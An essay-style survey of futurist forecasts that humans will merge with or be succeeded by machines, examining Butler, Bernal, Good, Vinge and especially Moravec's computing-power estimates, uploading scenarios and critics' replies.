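# Futurist forecasts that humans will merge with machines or be succeeded by them, and the technological trends behind them

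## Merger, succession and the argument from technological trends

Since the middle of the nineteenth century, some writers, scientists and engineers have forecast that machines will become the leading form of intelligence on Earth. They disagree about what will happen to people. *Merger* is the forecast that people will join with machines, through implants or by copying their minds into computers, until nobody can tell the two apart. Its best-known advocate is the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects it by 2045. *Succession* is the forecast that machines will replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence, whether or not humans survive. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave it its modern form in a 1988 book that presents intelligent robots as the children of the human mind. Successionists are people who would welcome succession or help to bring it about, as distinct from people who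 expect it but dread it.

Merger and succession are harder to separate in practice than in theory. Someone who replaces their brain cells one at a time with synthetic parts ends up as a machine, and it is not obvious whether a human is still there. The British futurist David Wood, in *Future Technology*, points out that merger assumes AI will improve slowly enough for humans to stay in charge, as they did while getting used to spectacles, pacemakers and cochlear implants. Wood was writing about a talk by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who compared a sudden jump in AI to an intercity train at full speed. Such a train is moving too fast to board, and if AI jumps ahead in the same way, people who expected merger may get succession instead.

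Succession also differs from what AI researchers call loss of control. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On their account, people can lose control because AI disrupts the things they depend on, even if no AI gains control of anything, so a society could lose control without being succeeded. People who deliberately handed the world to machines would be setting a goal and achieving it, at least until the handover was complete.

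People who discuss these forecasts often conflate three claims: that machines can absorb or replace humanity, that they will, and that this would be good. Engineers can support the first claim by building something, or by showing that no known law of physics forbids it. Whether it will happen also depends on what firms, governments and voters decide. The claim that it would be good is a moral judgement and needs moral reasons. The crystallographer J. D. Bernal described this confusion at the start of *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), writing that there is a future of desire and a future of fate, and that human reason has never learnt to separate them.

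### The trend argument

Most modern forecasters of merger or succession rely on some version of the following argument.

1. Some measure of technical progress, usually computing power, has grown at a steady rate for decades.
2. It will go on growing at that rate, or faster.
3. At some point on the curve, machines will match human intelligence.
4. Machines will then pass humans and become the leading form of intelligence. (Advocates of merger add that people will take the new powers into themselves as this happens.)
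5. People should welcome this.

The growth in question is exponential, meaning that a quantity multiplies by the same factor in each equal period. The standard example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It goes back to Gordon Moore's *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965). Moore, then research director of the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, saw the number of components on the most economical chip doubling every year and expected this to last at least another decade. A laboratory chip of the time held about 60 components, according to *Silicon Valley's foundation stone* (Los Angeles Times, 2015). If we round this to 64 for easier arithmetic, adding 64 components every year gives 704 after ten years, while doubling the number every year gives 64 × 2¹⁰, or 65,536, close to the 65,000 Moore forecast for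 1975.

Moore based his forecast on only five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, and later said that he "blindly extrapolated". He was still close. He had predicted ten doublings in ten years, and the number of components on a chip doubled nine times, according to *Better, Cheaper Chips* in the Los Angeles Times. In 1975 Moore lowered the expected rate to one doubling every two years, which meant that ten years of growth would multiply the number of components by 32 instead of 1,024.

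Moore's law concerns the number of components, which does not measure intelligence, so forecasters usually turn to price-performance, the amount of computing that a fixed sum of money buys, and compare it with an estimate for the human brain. Experts have disagreed enormously about how close computers are to the brain. Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) describes a workshop on machine thinking that the computer company Thinking Machines held in August 1992. A minority of the participants thought that the largest computers were within a factor of 1,000 of the brain's raw power. Most agreed with Moravec that parity was ten to forty years away. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, so computers might be short by a factor of ten billion.

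If computing power doubles every two years, a 1,000-fold increase takes about ten doublings, or 20 years, and a ten-billion-fold increase takes about 33 doublings, or 66 years. So a ten-million-fold disagreement about the brain's computing power moves the date by less than half a century. Exponential trends appeal to forecasters in large part because they turn huge errors about the brain into modest errors about the date. But this requires growth to continue for the whole 66 years, and many technologies slow down after an exponential phase (an S-curve). Vinge thought that if the brain really was that powerful, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because engineers couldn't automate the design of ever more complex chips. In that case, the change he predicted might never come.

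Wood reports Tallinn's reply to critics who say the forecast must fail because no exponential lasts forever. Tallinn says the shape of the curve is irrelevant, because progress only has to reach the point where computers are better than humans at writing software. Muehlhauser (2012) similarly argues that runaway growth in machine intelligence requires only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans. The reply seems right, since progress could reach that point before the curve flattens. However, the trend argument was attractive because it gave a date, and it cannot give one without the curve.

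A computer as powerful as a brain still needs the right software to think, and Vinge expected writing it to take many false starts. Tallinn argues that the longer this takes, the faster the available hardware will be, so the first human-level AI may start out on a machine several orders of magnitude more powerful than it needs. In that case, machines would pass human equivalence almost at once, leaving very little time for humans to merge with them.

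These claims are all empirical, although human equivalence also depends partly on which abilities people choose to count. The past growth of computing is documented. Its continuation, the arrival of human-level machines and their further progress are predictions, and evidence bears on them even if nobody can check them yet. Whether people should welcome the outcome is a value judgement that computing trends cannot support or refute, so a reader could accept every prediction in the list and still conclude that chip factories should close.

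Critics call the argument technocratic mainly because of this gap. They mean that it treats a political or moral choice about humanity's future as a question settled by technical facts and experts. A forecaster presents the trend and the date, which leaves everyone else to decide only how to adapt. The trend itself also depends partly on companies' choices. According to the Computer History Museum, Moore's prediction became a self-fulfilling prophecy because the semiconductor industry adopted it as a target and pushed its engineers to keep up.

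Vinge replies that if the change can happen, it will, because every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a country that bans it merely lets someone else get there first. This is a serious argument, but it is about politics, in particular whether rival governments can hold one another to an agreement, and a graph of hardware progress does not support it.

### Samuel Butler's two answers

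Samuel Butler (1863), an English writer living in New Zealand, claimed that humanity was building its own replacement a century before Moore's law. His *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a Christchurch newspaper signed "Cellarius", applied the theory of evolution to steam engines. The artist Joost Rekveld, in *darwin among the machines*, calls it the first text he knows of to contain the idea. He also doubts its assumption that humans hold any supremacy over the Earth for a successor to take.

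Butler reasoned by analogy that, just as plants had developed from minerals and animals from plants, a "mechanical kingdom" was now developing. In his account, usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for animals. The pocket watch, for example, descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and may one day drive them to extinction. People keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and Butler predicted that this power would be to machines what intellect has been to humans. He expected humans eventually to be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. He thought people might be quite comfortable in that position, because machines would still need them for feeding, repair and reproduction and so would have good reason to be kind. He added, in a tone typical of the piece, that the human taste for meat had greatly increased the happiness of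 farm animals.

Butler then called for war to the death against machines, saying that people should destroy every one of every sort. If anyone objected that this was impossible, he said, the objection only proved that human servitude had already begun. He took people's inability to give up an advantage as the best evidence of how bad things already were. Vinge later used the same fact to argue that nobody can prevent the outcome.

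The letter grew into the "Book of the Machines", a treatise in Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) that had persuaded the country of Erewhon to destroy its machinery. Its fictional author argues that an observer of the young Earth, a hot ball with a cooling crust, would have denied that anything conscious could ever come of it, yet it did. Machines have little consciousness now, he says, as molluscs do. But conscious beings have perhaps existed for twenty million years, and machines have made enormous strides in the last thousand. He fears how quickly machines are turning into something else, rather than any machine that already exists.

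That is the trend argument without measurements. The author assumes the twenty million years for the sake of argument and never states how fast anything is growing. He describes rapid change, expects it to continue and machines to overtake their makers, and wants to stop it.

*The Machines*, the closing chapter of the treatise, deals with people who would accept being superseded by machines. They say that the change will take ten thousand years or more, that it will be too gradual for anyone to feel insulted, and that humans will eat better under the machines than they do now. The author admits that giving up machines would hurt, and compares suddenly taking away steam power to doubling the population with no extra means of feeding it. His case against acquiescence rests on a feeling. He is horrified by the thought that anything could supersede his race, just as he would be by the thought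 that his remote ancestors were not human. Darwin's readers had recently learnt that their ancestors were not human, so Butler was probably making fun of him. In Butler's story, the Erewhonians took him seriously. He had asked them to destroy three hundred years of improvements, and they settled on 271 after years of arguing over whether to spare a type of mangle popular with washerwomen. Civil wars followed and nearly ruined the country.

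The novel also contains one serious reply to the treatise, an early theory of merger. Its author argues that machines are limbs people keep outside their bodies, which makes man a "machinate mammal". A spade lengthens the forearm, a pocketbook holds the memory, and a train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. On this view, machines cannot take over from humanity because they are already part of it. He notes that only millionaires have the full set of limbs, and he worries that the body might wither from disuse until only "soul and mechanism" remain. Butler had tried out this view in a second newspaper article soon after the first, and his later preface connects it with a theory of life that he went on to defend in earnest. He had therefore written arguments for succession, for merger and for smashing the machines before anyone had built an electronic computer.

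### J. D. Bernal's mechanical humanity

Unlike Butler, who was joking, Bernal offered a programme. He was an Irish crystallographer and a committed Marxist, and at least three of his protégées won Nobel prizes, according to the historian Patrick McCray in *Worldly Devils* (2015). Bernal's short 1929 book is named after three obstacles to the rational soul: the physical world, the human body, and human desires and fears.

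Bernal begins his chapter on the body by describing a civilised worker's limbs as parasites that demand nine-tenths of the energy in food. In his view, the brain is the part that matters. Experimenters had already kept a dog's brain alive by supplying it with blood, and physiologists knew that nerve signals are electrical, so he reasons that surgeons should in time be able to connect a living human brain to instruments and motors. He imagines a person spending sixty to a hundred and twenty years in an ordinary body, with time for dancing, poetry and love, before an unpleasant operation to remove the brain from it. The brain then sits in a short, rigid cylinder, in fluid at an even temperature, with an artificial heart, lungs and digestive system outside. It sees through an optical box that switches between telescopes, microscopes and television. Its hands may be far away, and other people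 can use them too.

Bernal then describes linked minds. If a surgeon can connect a nerve to an electrical device, the device can connect it to another person's brain, by wire or radio. At first this would only improve the exchange of thoughts. Later the connection would become permanent, and several brains would function as one organism while each kept some individuality. This organism could outlive its members, because each would add its memories to a shared store before dying. Synthetic parts would gradually replace the brain cells, which Bernal thought would not interrupt consciousness. Merger would gradually become succession, with no clear dividing point, as the original human inheritance disappeared and a new life carried on its spirit with none of its substance.

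Bernal himself raises the obvious objection that an ordinary person could control the same machines from outside, without having their brain put in a cylinder. He answers that a transformed person is at least better off than a dead one, and that the natural body must become the limiting factor sooner or later. This answer is weak because nothing in the operation makes the brain think better. In a later chapter, Bernal concedes that the mental effects of such surgery are unpredictable and might wreck the whole organism.

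He also gave no dates. He thought forecasters could guess the direction of progress in a single field but not its speed, and that the speeds of different fields affect one another. In the chapter called "Possibility", he said only that something like his scheme had "about an even chance" of occurring. Later forecasters describe the same future, but they predict it using a measured rate of progress, which he explicitly declined to use.

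In the same chapter, Bernal discusses who would go through the transformation, in the most openly technocratic passage in this early literature. He expected scientific experts to run more and more of the world through bodies that are officially only advisory. Perhaps a tenth of the population, the scientists and people who think like them, would mechanise themselves and leave for space. Everyone else would stay behind in peace and plenty, and the rulers could use psychology to keep them docile while they believed they were free. If they ever noticed that something terrifying had happened, it would be too late to do anything about it. The Earth might become a "human zoo", so well managed that its inhabitants did not know they were in one.

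Bernal saw two obstacles to the split. Science has to recruit talent from the whole population, and scientists are emotionally conservative and would be shocked to hear that they were founding a new species. He expected both obstacles to weaken with time. He leaves open whether the result would be good, writing that it should please scientists and humanists alike but somehow fails to. He ends by asking whether people should turn away from a future that offends their earliest desires or change those desires.

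### Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity

Bernal's mechanised humans improve themselves by surgery. The statistician I. J. Good proposed a faster mechanism in 1965. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The argument gives a reason for machines to keep improving after they match humans, and it doesn't depend on extrapolating a trend. It does not establish how large each improvement would be, and if each generation were harder to design than the last, the explosion might stop. Good thought it more likely than not that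 someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, which did not happen. He called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He was advocating the machine as well as forecasting it, since the paper opens by stating that human survival depends on building it early.

Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, combined Good's idea of an intelligence explosion with the trend in hardware. His 1993 essay, written for a NASA symposium, popularised the word "singularity" for the point at which greater-than-human minds begin to drive progress and the old models of the future stop working. He named four routes to it: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. Relying largely on the steady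 progress of hardware, he said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought human extinction was possible and that there might be worse outcomes. The best he could hope for was that humans would become their own successors. Even this troubled him, because a mind that lives indefinitely has to keep growing, and he could not say how much fellow-feeling it would eventually have for the person it had been.

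## Hans Moravec's robots as children of the mind

Vinge doubted that a mind that kept growing would feel much for the person it had been. Hans Moravec had forecast a similar future five years earlier and was far more cheerful about it. He ran the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and in *Mind Children* (1988) he described a "postbiological" world in which humanity's artificial progeny have usurped it. A passage in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec* shows that he did not regard this as oblivion. He thought people could be as content to leave the world to robots as to their own children.

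### Culture as the new inheritance

Moravec's argument starts from the fact that people inherit both genes and culture. Genes pass from parents to children and change over many generations. Culture, which includes skills, knowledge and tools, passes between any people who can teach and learn, and it can change within a lifetime. In Moravec's account, movable type greatly sped up the flow of culture and therefore its evolution. In the 1991 essay *The Universal Robot*, Moravec wrote that the share of essential human activity taking place outside human bodies and minds had been rising steadily, and that intelligent machines might complete the trend.

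So far, culture has needed people to carry it. A machine that could learn, invent and build other machines would remove that need, and culture could go on evolving without genes. In *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review for The New Yorker, Leithauser (1989) quotes Moravec's conclusion that our DNA "will find itself out of a job". Moravec saw present-day people as uncomfortable half-breeds of biology and culture, with many biological traits that no longer suit their minds. He counted robots as descendants because they would inherit the culture without the biology.

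Samuel Butler had already compared machines to a new kingdom of life, but his machines had a reason to be kind to people because they needed people to feed, repair and breed them. Moravec's robots would not have that reason, since they would build other robots themselves in factories in the asteroid belt.

In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), Moravec estimated how much faster computers were growing than nervous systems had. He compared the largest nervous systems of each geological period with the memory of large computers. Worm-like animals had perhaps a few hundred neurons 570 million years ago, and the first electromechanical computers had a few hundred bits in about 1940. Early fish had perhaps 100,000 neurons 470 million years ago, and computers reached 100,000 bits by 1955. Computers grew about as much in ten years as nervous systems had in a hundred million, which is ten million times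 faster. Moravec admitted that matching one bit to one neuron was arbitrary. The choice doesn't affect the ratio between the two speeds, but it means the comparison can't show how intelligent a computer is. Moravec expected ordinary computers to reach 100 billion bits, matching the number of neurons in a human, within five years, but he did not expect human-level robots for decades after that.

The speed of cultural change might explain why machines would overtake people, but not why Moravec calls them children. The Futurist's *Robots* (1999) quotes his reason, which is that intelligent machines will grow from us, learn our skills and share our goals and values. The shared values matter most here, since few people would accept a machine as their heir if it had learnt their engineering but rejected everything they cared about. The evolutionary argument doesn't guarantee shared values, because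 competition between machines would favour whichever goals helped a machine to spread.

Moravec also used the comparison with children to deny that succession would mean extinction. *Superhumanism*, Platt's 1995 Wired profile, describes him as unworried about robots displacing people because he believes they will love us. In a passage from the profile archived by Elon University, Moravec says robots will no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents. But parents do die, and the species survives them because their children are human. If the only children were robots, humanity would be extinct in the ordinary sense, even if its culture survived. Moravec can reply that culture was the part worth keeping, but he would need to argue for that value judgement separately.

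### Retirement on Earth and evolution in space

Moravec's second book on the subject, *Robot* (1999), describes how the change might happen. He expected commerce to drive it. In his 2000 essay he began with a navigation unit that companies could fit to their existing industrial vehicles, such as forklift trucks and floor scrubbers. Income and experience from these would lead to robot vacuum cleaners that learn their way around a house, and commercial success would attract investment in more capable machines. Perhaps by 2010, "universal robots" the size of a person would have 5,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second) of computing power and be about as intelligent as a lizard. They could do almost any simple chore but would not adapt to changes. A second generation, with 100,000 MIPS, would learn from reward and punishment, as a mouse does. A third, with 5 million MIPS and a mind like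 a monkey's, would rehearse tasks in a simulated world before trying them.

According to The Futurist's account of *Robot*, machines would reach human intelligence around 2040 and take over research, engineering, marketing and executive decisions. Humanity could retire by 2050. In Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, Moravec says governments would tax companies to pension off workers who had lost their jobs to automation, starting with the oldest. They would then lower the retirement age step by step until it reached birth. Robots would run all the industries, and everyone would live on the proceeds.

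Meanwhile, the robot companies would compete for customers, which would drive them into space to mine asteroids and look for energy. There they would repair, reproduce and redesign themselves at will, so they would evolve as organisms do. Some might be spread over huge distances, with a base in one place and a fleet of ships in another, and others might be a few millimetres long. Moravec also imagined a "bush robot", a metre-long stem that keeps branching until it ends in a trillion fingers, which could work on almost every cell of a patient's body at once.

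Moravec conceded that people might end up like animals in a nature reserve, or like pets. The arrangement also depends on companies continuing to pay tax to people who are far less intelligent and own them only on paper. Governments can tax companies today because they can inspect their books, seize their property and jail their directors. It is hard to see how retired humans could do any of this to a company run by superhuman minds, especially one in the asteroid belt. Moravec seems to rely on the robots' goodwill, but robots in space would evolve under competition, and goodwill towards distant pensioners would put them at a disadvantage.

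### From one retina to a whole brain

To put dates on his forecasts, Moravec needed to know how much computing power a human mind requires. He gave his fullest answer in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). Nobody knew how to measure the computing power of a whole brain, so he began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand it fairly well, and engineers had written programs that do a similar job for robots.

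The retina reports edges and movement at about a million points in the image, and it handles about ten images a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. The estimate follows by multiplication:

- 1 million detections × 100 instructions = 100 million instructions for each image.
- 100 million instructions × 10 images a second = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS, for the retina.
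- 1,000 MIPS × 100,000, because the brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, = 100 million MIPS for the brain.

Moravec estimated that matching the human brain would take 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions a second. He thought human-like machines would make economic sense only once their "brains" cost about $1,000, so he asked when $1,000 would buy this much computing power. He plotted the price-performance of 150 machines from 1900 to 1997 and found that it had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every year by the late 1990s. Going from a 100-MIPS machine in 1998 to 100 million MIPS takes about 20 doublings, which would end in 2018 at the fastest of these rates, 2028 at the middle one and 2038 at the slowest. Moravec predicted that $1,000 machines would reach this level in the 2020s.

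Moravec knew that many engineers expected the growth to stop. They had said the same in the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip were about 3 micrometres across and experienced people listed many reasons why they could not get much smaller. Research laboratories already had solutions, and manufacturers adopted them when they had to. Moravec concluded that financial incentives would lead to solutions again. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who treats a list of known obstacles as decisive, but passing one predicted limit doesn't prove that no limit exists.

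Moravec checked the brain estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions for each position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to a 3-million-MIPS computer, with about a thirtieth of the power Moravec estimated for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov, perhaps the best player ever, could apply his brain to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency, which would be consistent with how evenly the two were matched.

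The chess match is weak support for Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power. Nobody had measured how efficiently Kasparov used his brain, and Moravec got the figure of one thirtieth by dividing one of his numbers by the other. If his estimate for the brain had been ten times higher, an efficiency of one three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible. At most, the match counts against estimates below 3 million MIPS, because Kasparov could not have used more than his whole brain.

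The last multiplication is even more doubtful, since it assumes that a cubic millimetre of retina does as much computing as a cubic millimetre of any other part of the brain. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is a flat, highly optimised and repetitive structure, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute far more. He preferred to count neurons. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina, which would bring the estimate down to between 1 million and 10 million MIPS. (Sandberg wrote that this made Moravec's figure too small, but a smaller ratio makes it too large.) He then tried another method, counting signals between the small columns of cells that make up the cortex:

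- 100 million columns, each connected to about 1% of the others, gives 10¹⁴ links.
- 10¹⁴ links × 100 signals a second = 10¹⁶ signals a second.
- At one instruction for each signal, this comes to 10 billion MIPS.

Sandberg's lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of 10,000. That difference moves the date by about 13 years if computing power doubles every year, and by about 27 years if it doubles every two years.

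Moravec replied that evolution can build one large neuron or two small ones from the same materials, so he expected it to get the most computing out of each unit of volume, however many cells that takes. He also accepted that his estimate could be too high or too low, because the retina might be unusually efficient, since vision matters so much, or unusually inefficient, since it has to be thin and transparent. Two years later he called the step from retina to brain "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

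Moravec also assumed very efficient software. Dividing 100 million MIPS among 100 billion neurons gives each neuron 1,000 instructions a second. He said this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. His estimate was of the computing power needed for a program that does the same job as a large group of neurons without simulating each one.

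### How the forecast moved

Moravec had been making such estimates since the early 1970s, and he later published a frank history of them, *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). The table follows that history.

| When he made the estimate | Method | Operations a second | Type of machine | Budget | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Counting switching operations in the brain | 10¹² | About a million linked microprocessors | A few billion dollars | Mid-1980s |
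| Late 1970s | The same | 10¹² | Supercomputer | An effort like that of the weapons laboratories | About 2000 |
| Mid-1980s, for *Mind Children* | Retina, scaled up by number of neurons | 10¹³ | Small computer | $10,000 | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s, for *Robot* | Retina, scaled up by volume | 10¹⁴ | Personal computer | $1,000 | About 2030 |

The date slipped by about 46 years in a quarter of a century, mainly because Moravec had first assumed that a government would pay for an AI project on the scale of the Apollo programme, and nobody did. Between the first and last rows, the estimate of the computing required rose 100-fold, while the budget fell about three-million-fold, if "a few billion dollars" means three billion. In 1974 Moravec had found that the cost of transistors was falling 100-fold every decade. At that rate, the higher estimate adds 10 years and the smaller budget adds about 32.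 By 2004 the computing power he had called for in *Mind Children* existed in a cluster of 1,100 Macintosh computers at Virginia Tech, but it cost about $6 million and roboticists could not use it.

His dates therefore always depended on a guess about politics and markets as well as on a trend in hardware. In the last revision, Moravec raised the target tenfold and cut the budget tenfold, yet the date hardly moved, because new data showed that prices had been falling faster. He had a reason for each change, but another forecaster with equally good reasons could have chosen differently. Sandberg, for example, counted neurons in a way close to the method Moravec had used for *Mind Children* and then dropped.

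### Hardware or ideas?

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI and Moravec's adviser at Stanford University, thought forecasts based on computing power missed the point, because he believed that existing computers were already powerful enough for human-level intelligence and that the field lacked ideas. As Moravec recalls, McCarthy joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. In a draft review of a book by the physicist Roger Penrose, McCarthy (1990) wrote that conceptual problems remained and that solving them might take five years or five hundred. If he was right, trends in computer prices cannot be used to predict when human-level machines will arrive.

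McCarthy nevertheless helped *Mind Children* into print. In 1986 Harvard University Press asked him to assess the manuscript, and in his *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986) he recommended publication because the book had many interesting ideas, some of which convinced him. He told the publisher that the forecasts of computer speed were "rather well known material", and in his private notes he called them rather dull, though not inaccurate. He also wanted Moravec to admit how much wishful thinking lay behind some of his ideas, such as molecular-scale computers, and suggested expanding the chapter on personal identity. Most of his other points were corrections, including the spelling of von Neumann's name. He readily accepted the hardware trend because he thought it had little to do with when intelligent machines would arrive.

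Moravec thought McCarthy and others had made "a giant mistake" in trying to reproduce only the conscious surface of human thought. *Mind Children* points out that programmers had found it easier to make a computer play expert chess than to make a robot move the pieces. Moravec argued that this was because evolution has improved perception and movement over a billion years, while deliberate reasoning is a thin and recent layer. Computers therefore seemed powerful to researchers working on reasoning but hopelessly weak to those working on vision.

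Moravec also argued from the history of AI that hardware had been holding the field back. The price of computing fell enormously between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS because research budgets fell just as fast. *Power and Presence* (1998) traces the decline from $10 million machines in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. After 1990 the power available to AI researchers rose, reaching several hundred MIPS by 1998, and robots that had struggled to cross a room began to drive across the country.

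The economist Robin Hanson asked Moravec why, if hardware sets the pace, one shouldn't sack most AI researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Hanson also noticed that Moravec's examples, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that many researchers had avoided because they thought computing power was the bottleneck. Those researchers had chosen problems where they thought the bottleneck was knowledge. Progress in chess and speech recognition could follow hardware perfectly without showing that progress on these other problems would do the same.

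Moravec answered the first question with a simple model. He imagined 1,000 researchers with 100-MIPS computers who need 100 million MIPS to succeed. If the cost of computing halves every year, they succeed in year 20. If half of them lose their jobs and the rest get computers twice as powerful, the hardware is ready in year 19. With only ten researchers left, it is ready in year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then. Hanson pointed out that the model needed a figure for how much trial and error the job would take. Without one, it might equally justify doing no research until the hardware was cheap and then hiring millions of people.

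Moravec conceded the main point, that with enough hardware other bottlenecks would appear, and maintained only that computing power was the limiting factor at the time. That is probably the most his evidence can support. It explains why robots improved in the 1990s, but it doesn't show that a machine with the computing power of a brain would soon have the abilities of one. To support that further claim, he argued that because evolution had produced intelligence in small steps, each useful in itself, engineers should be able to follow the same path without any Einsteins.

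### Moving a mind into a machine

Moravec thought people could move into machines themselves as well as leave robot heirs. They would do so through mind uploading, which he usually called downloading. This means copying the organisation of a brain into a computer so that the mind runs there. In the most famous passage of *Mind Children*, he imagines a robot surgeon doing this layer by layer while the patient is awake, which is possible because cutting the brain causes no pain.

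The surgeon studies a thin layer of brain tissue and writes a program that produces the same signals. While the patient presses a button, electrodes override the tissue and the program does its work. Once the patient has tried this a few times and noticed no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the tissue and starts on the next layer. Eventually the skull is empty and the abandoned body dies. The patient, who never lost consciousness or even a train of thought, carries on in a machine.

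Leithauser describes two gentler versions from the book. In one, a computer connects to the bundle of nerves between the brain's halves, learns to predict the signals passing through it, and gradually takes over as the brain declines with age. In the other, a person wears a recording device for years, and its data become the memory of a new mind.

The surgeon's program would need to reproduce the signals of real tissue, and Moravec says that 100 million MIPS, his estimate for a robot of human intelligence, is probably too little to simulate real neurons. The surgery would therefore need a more powerful computer than such a robot would. If so, robots would overtake people before anyone could be uploaded, unless the robots did the surgery, as they do in his story.

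All these procedures rely on what Moravec called the pattern-identity position. On this view, a person is a pattern of mental activity and survives if the pattern continues, whatever it runs on. This fits the ordinary belief that people survive even though the matter in their bodies changes all the time.

The usual objection is that a copy is someone else. Suppose the surgeon scans the brain without damaging it and then starts the program. The patient and the program now have the same pattern, so on the simplest version of Moravec's view they are the same person. But they can go to different cities, where they soon have different experiences, and either could die without the other noticing. They are therefore two people, so having the same pattern cannot be enough to make them the same person.

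Gradual replacement could also produce two claimants, if the surgeon kept the discarded tissue alive and reassembled it afterwards. The one made of the original cells seems to have the better claim, which would be a problem for Moravec if he answered that only gradual replacement preserves the person. He could add that a person survives only if there is no rival, but then whether you survive an operation would depend on what someone did with the discarded tissue. He also wanted people to keep copies of themselves in several places as insurance against death, so he can't consistently rule out copying.

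Moravec would do better to give up the claim that a copy is strictly identical to the original person, and say instead that each copy is an equally good continuation of the original and that this is all anyone should want. Some people would find that enough, but others would not be comforted, when dying, to know that a replica would soon wake up. They disagree about what is worth caring about in survival, and better scanning technology would not settle that.

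Moravec's later *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992) causes another problem for the pattern view. It describes a future in which machines have turned much of the universe into computers, and uploaded people must compete with AIs to earn memory space and processing time. The uploaded people are slow and need more computing power because they carry simulated bodies and have to see data as coins or books. To keep up, they remove the simulated body, then the parts of the mind that interpret the senses, and then replace their inner thought processes with programs bought from the AIs. Moravec says the resulting mind could in no sense be considered human any longer. Hardly any of the original pattern is left by then, so if a person is a pattern, the person has gone, and merger has been a slow route to succession, as it was for Bernal. Moravec could reply that people also change a great deal between childhood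 and old age, but those changes don't involve replacing parts of the mind with a competitor's programs.

### Penrose's review and Moravec's replies

Penrose (1990) attacked the theory of mind behind the surgery in *Matter Over Mind*, a review of *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books. He called the description of the operation one of the book's more horrific passages and doubted that the patient would survive. He argued that the patient might well not notice if the surgeon switched off a small part of the brain, but as more of it went, less of the patient would be left to notice anything. Awareness might fade away without the patient raising any alarm, whatever the computer went on to do.

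This is a good objection to the button because the surgeon designs the program to send the rest of the brain the same signals as the tissue it replaces. The patient will therefore report no difference, whether or not the program contributes anything to experience. Even if the test shows that the program works, it can't show that anyone is still conscious at the end. Moravec's supporters can reply that it would be very strange for awareness to fade while the patient went on talking about it normally, but nobody has shown that this is impossible.

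Penrose described three theories of consciousness and complained that Moravec had taken the first for granted even though it was controversial. That theory, which Penrose called strong AI, holds that thinking is computation and that any machine running the right computation would be conscious. The second, which he associated with the philosopher John Searle, holds that a computer could imitate everything the brain does without being conscious. The third, his own, holds that conscious thought involves physical processes that no computer can imitate.

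Each theory has different consequences for succession. If strong AI is true, Penrose accepted that people would eventually have to face something like Moravec's future, though perhaps not within the forty years Moravec had allowed. If Penrose is right, machines will never truly understand anything and people will stay in charge. Searle's view leads to the worst outcome, in which machines could outdo people at everything and take over without being conscious. This matters to anyone who welcomes robots as children, because an unconscious machine would not be a child.

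Penrose also thought Moravec had failed to separate established science from wild speculation. His main example was Moravec's suggestion that future computers could work out the past in enough detail to bring every dead person back to life. Penrose answered that no increase in computing power would make this possible. McCarthy, who had no doubt that machines could think, had made a milder complaint about wishful thinking before the book appeared.

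Five years later, in *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains*, Moravec (1995) replied to Penrose's own theory, which Penrose had based on a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel. For any consistent set of formal rules rich enough to express arithmetic, there is a true statement that the rules cannot prove. Penrose argued that human mathematicians can see that such a statement is true, so they cannot be following a set of rules. Moravec's reply is a comic dialogue in which a robot offers Penrose the sentence "Penrose must err to believe this sentence." Penrose can't believe it without making a mistake, but everyone else can see that it is true. Humans therefore have the same kind of blind spot as machines, and it doesn't make them inferior.

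In the dialogue, Penrose protests that this is only a word game. The robot replies that a program able to do all of mathematics would be too long for him to read in a lifetime, so he could never examine its unprovable statement either. This seems to be the stronger point, because a mathematician must know that the program's rules are consistent before he can know that the statement is true. Nobody could check that for a program that long or for a human brain.

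None of this addresses Searle's view, which Moravec took up separately. Searle had imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding a word. In a January 1999 letter to The New York Times, Moravec called the argument absurd, because the man would need perhaps 50,000 years of work to produce one second of intelligent conversation. He is right that people have no reliable intuitions about a process on that scale, but this also means their intuitions can't show that it would be conscious, so the patient on the operating table would still be taking a risk.

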